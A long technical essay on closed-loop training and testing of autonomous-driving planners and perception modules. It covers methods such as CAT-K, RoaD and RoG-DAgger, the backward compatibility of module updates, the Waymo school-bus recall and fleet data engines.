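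NAVSIM was still widely used in 2026, but increasingly as one test among several. *BLUE* (2026) presents a driving model that uses language and adds NAVSIM to three CARLA benchmarks to test it on real recordings, but acknowledges that NAVSIM does not model long interactions or compounding error. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran log-trained planners in closed loop for different lengths of time. The correlation between log scores and driving performance fell sharply once a run lasted longer than a single planned path. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* adds a closed-loop test for planners trained only on NAVSIM. The test uses HUGSIM, which reconstructs recorded streets in 3D, renders a new image at every step and lets the surrounding vehicles react.

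## End-to-end driving networks and the loop that remains

The camera-based networks UniAD and VAD learn perception and planning together. Joint training is partly meant to stop errors from building up between modules. But an end-to-end network's steering still changes what its cameras record, so the images it receives on the road can differ from its training images, as they did for ALVINN.

### Errors inside the software and errors through the road

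If a planner was trained on perfect lists of objects, real detections differ from its training data because some cyclists are missing and some boxes are in the wrong place. This mismatch occurs even when the car is where the human driver was, so engineers can find it in a recording, but they can't use a recording to find the errors that perception makes once the planner's steering has taken the car somewhere new.

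A variant of the earlier lane example separates the two effects. As before, the crosswind adds 0.1 metres per step, the recorded driver removes half of the offset, and the log contains no offsets above 0.2 metres. In this variant, perception outputs half of the true offset up to 0.3 metres, and 0.15 metres for anything larger. A controller designed for true offsets removes half of what it receives. That is at most 0.075 metres per step, less than the wind adds, so the car leaves its lane. Joint training adjusts both parts until the steering matches the driver's. The controller then removes the full perceived offset, and the car settles at 0.2 metres.

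Now suppose that joint training leaves a small steady error, so that the steering always removes 6 centimetres too little. The error measured on the log is 6 centimetres in every frame. When the network drives, the car drifts towards an offset of 0.32 metres, but the perceived offset stops rising beyond 0.3 metres. The network then removes only 0.09 metres per step while the push adds 0.1, and the car crosses the 0.8-metre limit at step 55. With an error of 4 centimetres, it would have settled safely at 0.28 metres. Joint training could not correct perception beyond 0.3 metres because no training image came from there.

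### Queries instead of boxes

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced UniAD, a single network for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning. Its parts pass each other *queries*, lists of numbers that can hold more about a road user than a box and a label. During training, the software can trace an error in the planned path back through the forecast to perception, and adjust all three stages. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), UniAD marked a turning point because it treated perception and prediction as means to better planning instead of separate goals.

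The conference slides for *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* include a scene in which the detector missed an object but the planner still gave weight to that region. A planner that received only boxes would have had no information about the object. *UniTeD* (2026) reported that training perception and planning jointly raised its NAVSIM score by 2.8 points over training them separately. Because NAVSIM starts every plan from the human driver's position, the gain shows that the modules fit together better, but it doesn't test how the car's own driving changes its later inputs.

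*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) pointed out that UniAD's developers had tested it only in open loop. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) lists a closed-loop success rate of just 16% for UniAD on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. SimLingo, a newer end-to-end network that also learned from recorded expert driving, does much better at 67%, but still fails on a third of the routes.

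### What engineers lose with the interface

A perception contract has to bound a signal, such as the estimated distance from the lane's centre. UniAD still outputs boxes, but its planner acts on the queries, so a proof that the boxes are accurate does not limit what the planner does. Acting on the queries lets the planner respond to an undetected object, but it also means the planner can ignore an object that was detected. Removing the intermediate tasks altogether makes this problem worse, and *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* calls that design "inadequate in safety guarantee and interpretability".

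End-to-end driving networks also take more computation to train in closed loop because they need rendered camera images, while a planner that takes lists of objects can train in a top-down simulator without images. NVIDIA's survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* identifies the computation needed for rendering and the gap between simulated and real images as the main complications. The top-down simulator usually supplies perfect objects, though, so the interface mismatch returns when a planner trained there receives real detections. Developers of modular systems can avoid rendering if they leave out perception errors or model them separately, whereas end-to-end training includes those errors automatically, provided that the simulated images cause the same ones as real images.

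### What "observation shift" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues, whose BridgeSim platform runs log-trained planners in closed loop, attribute the planners' failures there to "observational domain shift" and "objective mismatch", and call the second the primary cause. The terms are misleading, and this ranking is not evidence against closed-loop distribution shift. To measure observational shift, they changed how the images were rendered and kept the sequence of vehicle states fixed, which excluded drift by design. A separate network that translated the features of one kind of image into those of the other recovered much of the lost accuracy.

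Any shift caused by the planner's own steering therefore falls under objective mismatch. If $r$ is the reward for one step, $\rho_{\text{human}}$ the distribution of states in the log and $\rho_\pi$ the distribution under policy $\pi$, a simplified version of the two objectives is

$$J_{\text{log}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\text{human}}}\big[r(s,\pi(s))\big], \qquad J_{\text{road}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi}}\big[r(s,\pi(s))\big].$$

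When the reward is the same on both sides, only the distribution of states differs. Zhao and colleagues' objective mismatch also includes neighbours' reactions and scoring a whole path when the car will follow only its beginning. Their experiments do not measure these parts separately, so closed-loop shift could account for most of the mismatch or little of it.

Their remedy leaves the driving network unchanged. Software translates the image features, scores each path the network proposes, and replaces the previous plan only if the best new path scores higher. In eight-second runs, this raised the driving score of a planner called DiffusionDrive from 43 to 68 and that of another, RAP, from 52 to 81, while the human's recorded drive scored 91. Apparently the networks had often proposed a good path but chosen a worse one. However, the new scoring rule uses the same components as the benchmark,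 and it assumes an accurate map and accurate estimates of the neighbours' speed and acceleration. PDM-Closed had a similar advantage on nuPlan. The selection also lowered DiffusionDrive's score for comfort relative to its recent motion from 92 to 36.

### An expert who sees too much

In CARLA, the expert is usually a program that reads true positions from the simulator, including those of road users hidden from the car's cameras. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) traces part of the closed-loop gap to this difference between what the expert and the network can see. Suppose a parked van appears in 100 similar training images and hides a child in 10 of them. The expert brakes fully, but only in those 10. A network that learns the average response will brake at a tenth of full strength every time, which is wrong in all 100. The network could have imitated an expert that slowed down for every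 parked van.

Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert to brake only for road users in the cameras' view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave wider margins when turning across oncoming traffic. The expert drove no better than before. They then trained an existing network on the same amount of data as before, now from the new expert. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. On Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, the network's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9.

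The expert also knew the whole route, while the network received a single target point. Nguyen and colleagues changed how the network processed this point and then gave it three points instead of one. These changes raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3 but also made the car leave its route more often. Jaeger and colleagues had found that cars often recovered by steering straight for the nearest point, and the new network did this less.

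None of these gains required data from the network's own drives. This fits the theory of compounding error, in which a lower error rate on the expert's states also improves worst-case performance on the road. The larger gain on long routes, where mistakes have more time to accumulate, also fits the theory, though Bench2Drive left less room for improvement.

### Less time before a collision

Zhong and colleagues looked for the shift by comparing *time to collision* in SimLingo's training data and its Bench2Drive runs. This is the time left before two road users would hit each other if neither changed its motion. Values below two seconds were much more common when SimLingo drove. Its expert had rarely been in such situations, so the training data contained few examples of how to get out of them. About 80% of the failed routes involved collisions.

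This is close to a direct observation of closed-loop shift, although the expert and SimLingo drove different routes. Running the expert on the Bench2Drive routes would show how much of the difference comes from the routes.

### Four ways to practise in the loop

*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* classifies training methods along three axes: how the car's actions arise, how the environment responds, and what the training rewards. The actions can come from the network itself or from altered demonstrations such as PilotNet's shifted views. The response can come from real roads, a simulator or a learned world model like comma.ai's. The training target can be a demonstration, a reward or a mixture. Four recent methods differ on these axes as follows:

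| Method | Who chooses the moves | Source of the next observation | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | The network, with a preference for moves near the recording | Top-down traffic simulation | The move that leads back to the recording |
| RoaD | The network, with a preference for paths near the recording | Camera images of reconstructed streets | The path selected during the simulated drive |
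| RoG-DAgger | The network, until an expert takes over | CARLA | The expert's path and speed |
| MindDrive | The network | CARLA | A reward with penalties for infractions |

### CAT-K: choosing the likely move nearest the recording

DAgger needs an expert to label every new state, and nobody can ask the drivers in a recording what they would have done in states they never reached. Steering back to the recorded path could replace the expert's label, but it only makes sense if the simulated car is still doing roughly what the human did. If the human turned left at a junction and the simulated car went straight on, the way back to the recorded path may cross a pavement.

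Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, solved this with CAT-K, short for "closest among top K". Their traffic model chooses every half second from 2,048 short movements. Let $f(s_t,c)$ be the state after movement $c$ and $\hat s_{t+1}$ the next recorded state. After ordinary behaviour cloning, training repeats these steps:

1. The model lists its $K$ most likely movements, and the simulator carries out the one that ends closest to the recording:
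$$c_t = \arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top-}K}\; d\big(f(s_t,c),\,\hat s_{t+1}\big).$$
2. The software searches all 2,048 movements for the one that would have ended closest to the recording, and makes it the training target.
3. After eight simulated seconds, training makes the targets more likely.

With $K=1$, the model follows its own first choice. With $K=2{,}048$, it follows the recording almost exactly, which is behaviour cloning again. On a small validation set, the realism score was 0.758 before this training. After it, the score was 0.636 with $K=1$, 0.742 with $K=5$ and 0.762 with $K=32$. Training on its own drives therefore made the model worse unless those drives stayed fairly close to the recording. In Waymo's traffic-simulation challenge, a model with 7 million parameters scored 0.770 after CAT-K, ahead of a 102-million-parameter model of the same family at 0.761.

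They also applied CAT-K to a planner for the ego vehicle and reported 25.7% fewer collisions and 33.9% less driving off the road. Over the 880 test scenarios, that means collisions fell from about 50 to 37 and off-road cases from about five to three. The off-road difference is too small to mean much. The planner received tracked objects and a map, so the experiment left out perception errors.

### RoaD: learning from the network's better drives

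CAT-K does not transfer easily to end-to-end networks. It needs a fixed list of short movements and an exact formula for their effect, while many end-to-end networks output paths several seconds long for a separate controller to follow. It also generates new drives at every training step, which would take far too much computation with camera images.

Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, drop the search for a correction and use the selected paths themselves as demonstrations. In a street scene reconstructed from a real recording, one round works like this:

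1. The network proposes 64 paths, each 6.4 seconds long.
2. The software selects the path whose first two seconds are closest to the human's.
3. If even that path is more than 3 metres away on average, the software blends it gradually into the human's path.
4. The simulated car starts along the result, the simulator renders new images, and the cycle repeats for a drive of 20 seconds.
5. The network then trains on the images and selected paths from all the drives.

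The original network had learned from 20,000 hours of human driving in 25 countries. RoaD added three drives in each of 8,251 scenes, or about 138 hours of simulation. In 920 new scenes, the results were:

| Training | Kilometres per incident | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.44 | 5.3% |
| More behaviour cloning on real recordings | 0.42 | 6.3% |
| Human drives, rendered in the simulator | 0.50 | 4.6% |
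| RoaD | 0.63 | 2.4% |
| RoaD without blending | 0.50 | 5.2% |
| RoaD, second round | 0.66 | 4.2% |

The third row shows that adapting to simulated images alone accounts for a little under a third of RoaD's improvement in distance. More surprisingly, the row without blending is no better than the row for rendered human drives. Most of the benefit of closed-loop training therefore depended on adding pieces of the human's path when the network produced no good option. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues count the second round as an improvement because the car drove further between incidents. It also drove outside the lane markings less often, but collisions rose from 2.4% to 4.2% of scenes.

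The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The evaluation also excluded incidents in which the car was more than 4 metres from the human driver's path, because the reconstructed images become unreliable there. The figures therefore leave out incidents at the largest deviations, where closed-loop shift should be greatest.

### RoG-DAgger: taking over before the last way out closes

Zhong and colleagues return to using an expert that has access to the simulator's true positions. When SimLingo is about to crash, PDM-Lite, the usual CARLA expert, brakes along a fixed route. The researchers simulated following PDM-Lite's advice in the moments before each collision and found that the car would still have crashed in roughly 30% of cases.

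Their expert, RoG-Expert, also tries paths shifted sideways, away from the other vehicle's direction of motion. Inside junctions, where stopping may be dangerous, it tries a quarter and half of the current speed as well as a full stop. It simulates each combination of path and speed using the car's controller and a simple model of the car's motion, and discards any in which the car collides or leaves the permitted lanes. Following Nguyen and colleagues, it ignores road users outside SimLingo's view.

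SimLingo then drives the training routes twice. In the first run, the expert takes over after an infraction. The dataset keeps two seconds on either side and pairs the frames before the takeover with the expert's advice. In the second run, the expert takes over earlier, when braking alone would no longer prevent a collision but another plan still would. The runs have to be separate because early takeovers prevent the failures that the first run is meant to collect. The two runs produced about 51,000 examples, which Zhong and colleagues mixed with the original data in a ratio of three to one.

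| Test in CARLA | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Fail2Drive, success in familiar scenarios | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Fail2Drive, success in unfamiliar scenarios | 55.0% | 66.0% |

A more conventional version of DAgger, with PDM-Lite as the expert, reached a success rate of only 66.7% on Bench2Drive, no better than SimLingo before the extra training. Yet PDM-Lite itself drives better than RoG-Expert, with a success rate of 92% against 82%. Training on the states the learner reached was not enough; the expert's actions also had to succeed and to depend on information available to the learner. Removing any one of the three changes to the expert and the takeover lowered the success rate by 4 to 5 points. These drops differ by only about two routes in 220,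 too few to show which change matters most.

LEAD achieved similar results without training on its network's own drives. Its network scored 42 on Longest6 v2 in the controlled experiments, compared with 44 for RoG-DAgger, and its final version scored 95 on Bench2Drive, compared with RoG-DAgger's 90. LEAD's network also used a laser scanner, and the final version had more data, so these scores do not establish which method is better. LEAD's results still show that a large gain in closed-loop driving need not come from training in closed loop. Applying RoG-DAgger to LEAD's network would show whether the two gains add up.

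### Rewards from the log and rewards from the drive

Reinforcement learning trains the network with a numerical reward for the results of its actions instead of with demonstrations. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) called it the most popular approach to closed-loop training. Canevaro and colleagues showed that it can work well without camera images when they trained a small network inside nuPlan. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues consider it impractical for end-to-end driving because a good reward is hard to define and trial and error needs too many rendered images.

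In Zhong and colleagues' comparison on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, MindDrive has a success rate of 55% after closed-loop reinforcement learning, while SimLingo has a success rate of 67% before any closed-loop training. The two are different networks, so the gap does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

For reinforcement learning to count as closed-loop training, the reward also has to come from states the model reaches through its own driving. DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, but its reward scores plans that start from logged scenes. It gets a higher NAVSIM score than the original, but when Zhao and colleagues let both drive for eight seconds, it scored 30 and the original scored 43. With traffic that reacted, the scores were 32 and 45. In the notation above, the added training raised a version of $J_{\text{log}}$ while $J_{\text{road}}$ fell.

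### From simulators to public roads

The driving results for BridgeSim's remedy, CAT-K, RoaD and RoG-DAgger all come from simulation. LEAD adds tests on real recordings, where pre-training on its simulated data improved open-loop scores, but its closed-loop results come from CARLA. In RoaD's closest approximation to a road test, Garcia-Cobo and colleagues trained with one kind of 3D reconstruction and tested in 75 scenes rebuilt with another. The distance between incidents rose from 0.33 to 0.58 kilometres, compared with 0.28 to 0.75 when the rendering stayed the same. Roughly half of the gain therefore depended on the renderer, and real camera images may differ more from either renderer's images than those differ from each other.

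comma.ai provides the clearest example of a deployed system that learned in a simulated loop. As Goff and colleagues reported, several hundred drivers used openpilot with a policy trained in the company's world model. In Zhao and colleagues' eight-second runs, a later release of openpilot scored 65, the highest of the 11 networks they tested without their remedy. It also had different training data from the others, so the score cannot show how much the training method contributed.

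Evidence from other developers is thinner. Gao and colleagues cite NVIDIA's 2026 guide to training its Alpamayo driving models further in closed loop, but the guide doesn't show that cars on the road use models trained this way. Three of RoG-DAgger's four authors are affiliated with CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, one of them jointly with a university. RoG-DAgger names its dependence on CARLA as an obstacle to using the method with real data, and proposes AlpaSim, the simulator used for RoaD, as the next step.

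## Retraining one module of a working stack

RoaD and RoG-DAgger retrain an end-to-end network as a whole. In a modular *stack*, the set of modules that run together in a vehicle, developers can replace one module and leave the others unchanged. A perception team may install a more accurate detector while the planning team sees no reason to change anything, and the car can still drive worse afterwards.

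### Two detectors and one planner

Suppose a detector finds the vehicle ahead in 95% of recorded frames, and most of the vehicles it misses are far away. The planning team has therefore limited the car's speed so that it can always stop within 50 metres. The detector has never missed a vehicle closer than 10 metres, so the planner forgets a vehicle as soon as one frame lacks it. This gets rid of false detections quickly. The perception team then trains a new detector that finds the vehicle in 97% of the same frames:

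| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Frames | Old detector misses | New detector misses | Only the new detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 m | 4,000 | 480 | 90 | 0 |
| 10 to 50 m | 5,800 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Under 10 m | 200 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 190 |

The new detector is much better at long range, where the planner needed little improvement, but it usually misses vehicles that fill the camera image. When the car stops behind a lorry, the lorry is missing from the planner's list in nine frames out of ten, and the planner, which was safe with the old detector, starts to pull forward.

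A perfect detector can even cause a failure if the planner has been tuned to compensate for the old detector's error. In the earlier lane example, suppose the old detector outputs only 40% of the true offset, and engineers have compensated by setting the steering strength $k$ to 2.1. Each step removes 84% of the true offset, and the car settles 12 centimetres from the centre. With an exact detector and the same $k$, each step removes 210% of the offset, so the car swings past the centre, a little further each time, and crosses the 0.8-metre limit at step 29.

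*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of dependence *entanglement* and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper describes entanglement within a single model, where a change in the distribution of one input can alter how the model uses all the others. A planner takes the detector's outputs as its inputs, so a new detector changes the distribution of many inputs at once.

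### Counting what an update breaks

A *negative flip* is a test case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate over $N$ test cases as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\#(\text{old right, new wrong})}{N}.$$

*Backward compatibility* is the share of previously correct cases that stay correct:

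$$C = \frac{\#(\text{both right})}{\#(\text{old right})}.$$

The new detector has 190 negative flips (1.9%) and 390 positive flips (3.9%). Its compatibility is 9,310 out of 9,500, or 98%. The error rate falls from 5% to 3% because $5 + 1.9 - 3.9 = 3$, so the accuracy figures give only the difference between the two kinds of flip.

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) adds a second score, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. For the new detector, this is 110 out of 300, or 37%. The other 190 are errors that the planner has never had to handle. The compatibility score alone can hide this, because a very accurate new model scores well on it even if all of its few errors are new.

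The formula for $C$ comes from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which studied updates where the downstream module is a person. Workers sorted objects with the help of a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and working out the answer themselves earned nothing, so workers profited only by learning when to trust the program. Halfway through, the program's accuracy rose to 85%. If the update brought new kinds of error, workers earned less than they would have without it, because they had to relearn when to trust the program.

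### New errors from the same data

Retraining a model can introduce new errors even when the training data stays the same. Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model twice on the same 6,000 examples, changing only the random seed. Both versions were about 70.5% accurate. On average, 5.5% of the first version's correct answers became wrong in the second, and about a fifth of the second version's errors were new. Yan and colleagues found that two copies of a large image-recognition network, trained from different starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images.

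More data can make the problem worse if the labels are unreliable. Srivastava and colleagues considered a company that checks scanned receipts against a list of fake names such as "G00gle", spelt with two zeros. They retrained the character recogniser on five times as much data, with a quarter of the labels swapped between lookalikes such as the digit 0 and the letter o. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. From the accuracy on each character, they calculated that the chance of misreading "G00gle" rose from 85% to 99%, and for another fake, "Nlke", from 55% to 86%. They did not run a real fraud check.

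### A captioning pipeline with one part corrected

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested directly whether better components make a better system. Their system wrote captions for photographs in three stages. A detector listed words for what it saw, a language model turned the words into 500 candidate captions, and a ranker chose the best one. Paid workers corrected the output of one stage by hand, and the remaining stages then ran as usual. Other workers judged the captions for 1,000 images:

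| Corrected stage | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting each stage helped on average, though the designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker. Correcting only the detector's objects raised the share to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting its objects and activities together. Correcting only its activities lowered the share to 57.1%. That drop is just seven images and could be chance, but the workers' corrections did cause some individual failures. For example, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the language model gave a bear in glasses too low a probability and described a person instead.

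Nushi and colleagues use the term *non-monotonic error* for cases where improving one component makes the whole system worse. Their image-captioning pipeline has no feedback loop, because a bad caption does not change the next photograph. A vehicle's driving stack can have the same problem, and its outputs can also move the vehicle into situations where the problem matters more.

### Keeping the old successes

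Developers can try to train the new model so that it keeps what the old one got right. The simplest way, which Bansal and colleagues proposed, is to give extra weight to training examples that the old model classified correctly. In Yan and colleagues' tests this barely reduced negative flips. Their own method, *focal distillation*, trains the new model to match the old model's outputs as well as the correct labels:

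$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\text{old model right on } i)\big]\; D_i .$$

$D_i$ is the distance between the two models' outputs on example $i$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the pull towards the old model is six times as strong where the old model was right. They tested it on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs:

| Update | Error, ordinary training | Error, focal distillation | Negative flips, ordinary training | Negative flips, focal distillation |
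|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again | 30.29% | 30.47% | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Larger network | 25.85% | 26.53% | 4.89% | 2.92% |
| Larger network and more data | 23.81% | 27.90% | 3.56% | 2.44% |

In the first row, the method removes almost two-thirds of the negative flips with practically no loss of accuracy. In the last row, it prevents 1.1 points of negative flips but lowers accuracy by 4.1 points. A new model with much more to learn loses more accuracy by staying close to the old one, so the method reduces accuracy most for the updates that developers most want.

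Using the average of 16 networks for both the old and the new model reduced flips to 1.7% in the first case without raising the error. But this multiplies the computation, and Yan and colleagues consider it impractical for large systems.

Whether a loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on which flips it prevents, but the flip rate counts all flips equally. In the detector example, 180 flips make the car pull forward behind a stationary lorry, while the other 10 may have no effect. A team that knew how the planner worked could give more weight to frames under 10 metres without changing the weight of the others.

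### Better detections and the decisions that follow

Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how often a better detector output leads to a worse driving decision. They ran the same detector at low and high image resolution and passed both outputs to the same controller or planner. Across their main tests, when the high-resolution output changed the decision's score, it made the score worse 34% to 62% of the time. In one frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution one had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software's position estimate, made from a single camera, put it inside, so the car would have braked hard unnecessarily.

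Under the braking controller, the score changed on only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across all 850 scenes of a larger test, using high resolution on every frame did not reliably improve braking. The braking rule is generic, so the harm probably did not come from tuning it to the low-resolution detector. Each test covered a single decision, so it leaves out any effects of the car's later motion.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a more favourable result in closed loop. The paper adapts published detectors to new vehicles and passes their detections to two planners, which then drive for 16 seconds among replayed traffic. With the adapted detectors, PDM-Closed succeeded more often in all three cases, mainly because it had fewer collisions, and Diffusion Planner did so in two of the three.

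PDM-Closed was a good candidate for such an improvement because its developers built it for nuPlan's true positions, and more accurate detections are closer to those. A planner that engineers have adjusted for years to one detector's typical errors may respond differently, and neither study tested one.

### Inputs that change with the module

Flip rates and compatibility scores compare two models on one fixed dataset, but a new module in a car also changes which inputs occur. In the detector example, only 2% of the recorded frames show a vehicle closer than 10 metres, because the car stopped early enough with the old detector. With the new detector, the car creeps towards vehicles after stopping behind them. Suppose frames with a vehicle under 10 metres away rise to 6% of the total, those with one between 10 and 50 metres away fall to 54%, and the miss rate at each distance stays the same.

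| | On the log | With the new detector driving |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new detector | 97.0% | 93.4% |
| Accuracy of the old detector on the same frames | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Negative flip rate | 1.9% | 5.5% |

The new detector is now less accurate than the one it replaced, although neither has changed since the test. The exact lane detector is a more extreme case. The car leaves its lane even though the detector makes no errors and therefore has no negative flips on any dataset and a compatibility of 100%.

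Retuning the planner would change the inputs again, and the detector might then need another round of training.

### Replaying logs and re-running scenarios

A *regression test* checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. In the kind that takes less effort, engineers run the old and new modules on the same recorded sensor data and compare the outputs frame by frame. They can also pass both outputs to the planner and compare its decisions, as Pham Cong and Ho did. In the detector example, comparing decisions would show the planner trying to pull forward behind the lorry but, like any open-loop test, would not show what happens once the vehicle moves.

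*Closed-loop re-simulation* starts from a recorded moment and lets the whole stack drive in a simulator. Engineers run both versions of the stack from the same start and count how many scenarios changed from pass to fail. Each scenario counts once, so the two versions can be compared even if they receive different inputs during it. Mei and colleagues scored whole rooms instead of camera frames for much the same reason.

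Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, tested updates to two learned planners this way. They trained each planner further on new nuPlan recordings, one type of scenario at a time, and compared the result with the original version. A scenario counted as a pass if the car drove for 20 seconds without causing a collision, leaving the road or going the wrong way, and made enough progress. These are the results for 56 scenarios with replayed traffic:

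| Planner and update | Passed before | Now fail | Now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights | 32 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF, small added layers | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF, added layers and stored older examples | 32 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner, all weights | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, small added layers | 48 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, added layers and stored older examples | 48 | 1 | 2 |

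Mixing in stored examples from earlier scenario types protected Diffusion Planner almost completely on this set of 56 scenarios. But on a larger set of 720, all eight updated planners that Li and colleagues tested, including Diffusion Planner, scored below their originals. Fifty-six scenarios are too few to rule out a modest loss.

Many of these updates would have passed the open-loop test. PlanTF's paths were closer to the human's after 6 of 12 updates, but its closed-loop score fell every time. Common measures of forgetting didn't show the loss either, because they compare the final planner with the version that had just been trained on each scenario type, and on average that version already drove worse than the original.

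Mixing scenario types during training recovered much of the performance lost by training on one type at a time, but the resulting planner still drove no better than the original. Like other nuPlan tests, these leave out any interaction with a detector.

Results for an updated module often give only the net change. *DriveAnchor* (2026) reports 215 net additional passes in 21,082 closed-loop cases after a planner was trained further. That could mean 215 new passes and no new failures, or 1,215 new passes and 1,000 new failures. A developer would need both counts to decide whether to release the planner.

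Even a complete count covers only the scenarios in the test set. If an update fails in one of every 1,000 encounters of some kind, engineers need to simulate about 3,000 such encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Waymo's August 2025 release

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo traced the failure to a release that changed one function and left an older one in place. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

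The cars had long included a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The failure "only manifested" with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the stationary car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

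The filing does not state whether the new prediction method was learned or whether it was more accurate overall. The case therefore documents entanglement between functions, but it does not prove that a better predictor made the cars drive worse. Replay might have revealed the first wrong decision, since cars running the older software had presumably stopped for many school buses and recorded the scene.

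Waymo responded by changing the priorities so that staying put for a school bus now outweighs clearing the way. It installed the new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The filing links the failure to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, from CBT News, reports a higher count of 19 incidents in Texas alone. Austin's school district reported another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update. Waymo maintained that its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The December violation may have had a different cause, or the update may not have covered every situation.

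Waymo found the earliest known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its cars on the road, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet.

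## Fleet data engines that collect their own failures

Companies with large fleets continuously monitor their released software, as Waymo did in the school-bus case, and turn what they find into training data. A *data engine*, or data flywheel, is a pipeline that selects and labels data from deployed vehicles, retrains the models on it and redeploys them. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025), which presents an open-source version, lists Cruise's 2020 system and Tesla's 2021 system as forerunners. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds Aurora and Momenta, among others.

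Like DAgger, a data engine can gather training data from states the current policy reaches. But it keeps only a small part of that data, and the selection rule affects both what the next model learns and how good that model appears.

### From a flagged clip to a new release

One round of the cycle usually goes like this:

1. A model runs in the fleet's cars. Either it controls the car, or it runs in *shadow mode*, where it processes live sensor data but its outputs never reach the steering or brakes.
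2. Software checks a set of *triggers*, rules that mark a moment as worth keeping. Typical triggers are a driver taking over, hard braking, or two models disagreeing.
3. The car uploads a clip of the seconds around that moment.
4. Large networks label the clip, and people correct the labels.
5. Engineers add the clip to the training data and retrain the model.
6. They test the new model, partly on old failures, and release it.

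A trigger can also be a search through stored logs. *Rekall* (2019) describes how a self-driving company used queries to find traffic lights that seemed to change colour in quick succession. Human labellers then examined the images, since the cause might be a normal change to red, a detector fault or a flashing yellow light.

Unlike the car, the labelling software can use later frames. If a lorry hides a cyclist for two seconds, the software can find the cyclist on the other side and work out the positions in between. These labels are equally valid no matter who was driving, so for perception the engine can label clips almost as completely as DAgger's expert would. For planning, the label has to be what a good driver would have done, and later frames show that only if someone did it.

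### Seven rounds to replace a radar

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the company's data engine at a computer-vision conference in 2021. Tesla wanted to replace its cars' radar with cameras. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the team spent four months developing more than 200 triggers. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* gives the number as 221. Some detected inconsistencies, for example between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. Others detected situations that might need special care, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof.

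The new network ran in shadow mode, and software compared its output with the old network's output, the radar and the driver's behaviour. After seven rounds, the dataset held a million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours of driving. Because the project succeeded, new cars were built without radar and can't supply the comparison between camera and radar, which was one of the engine's triggers.

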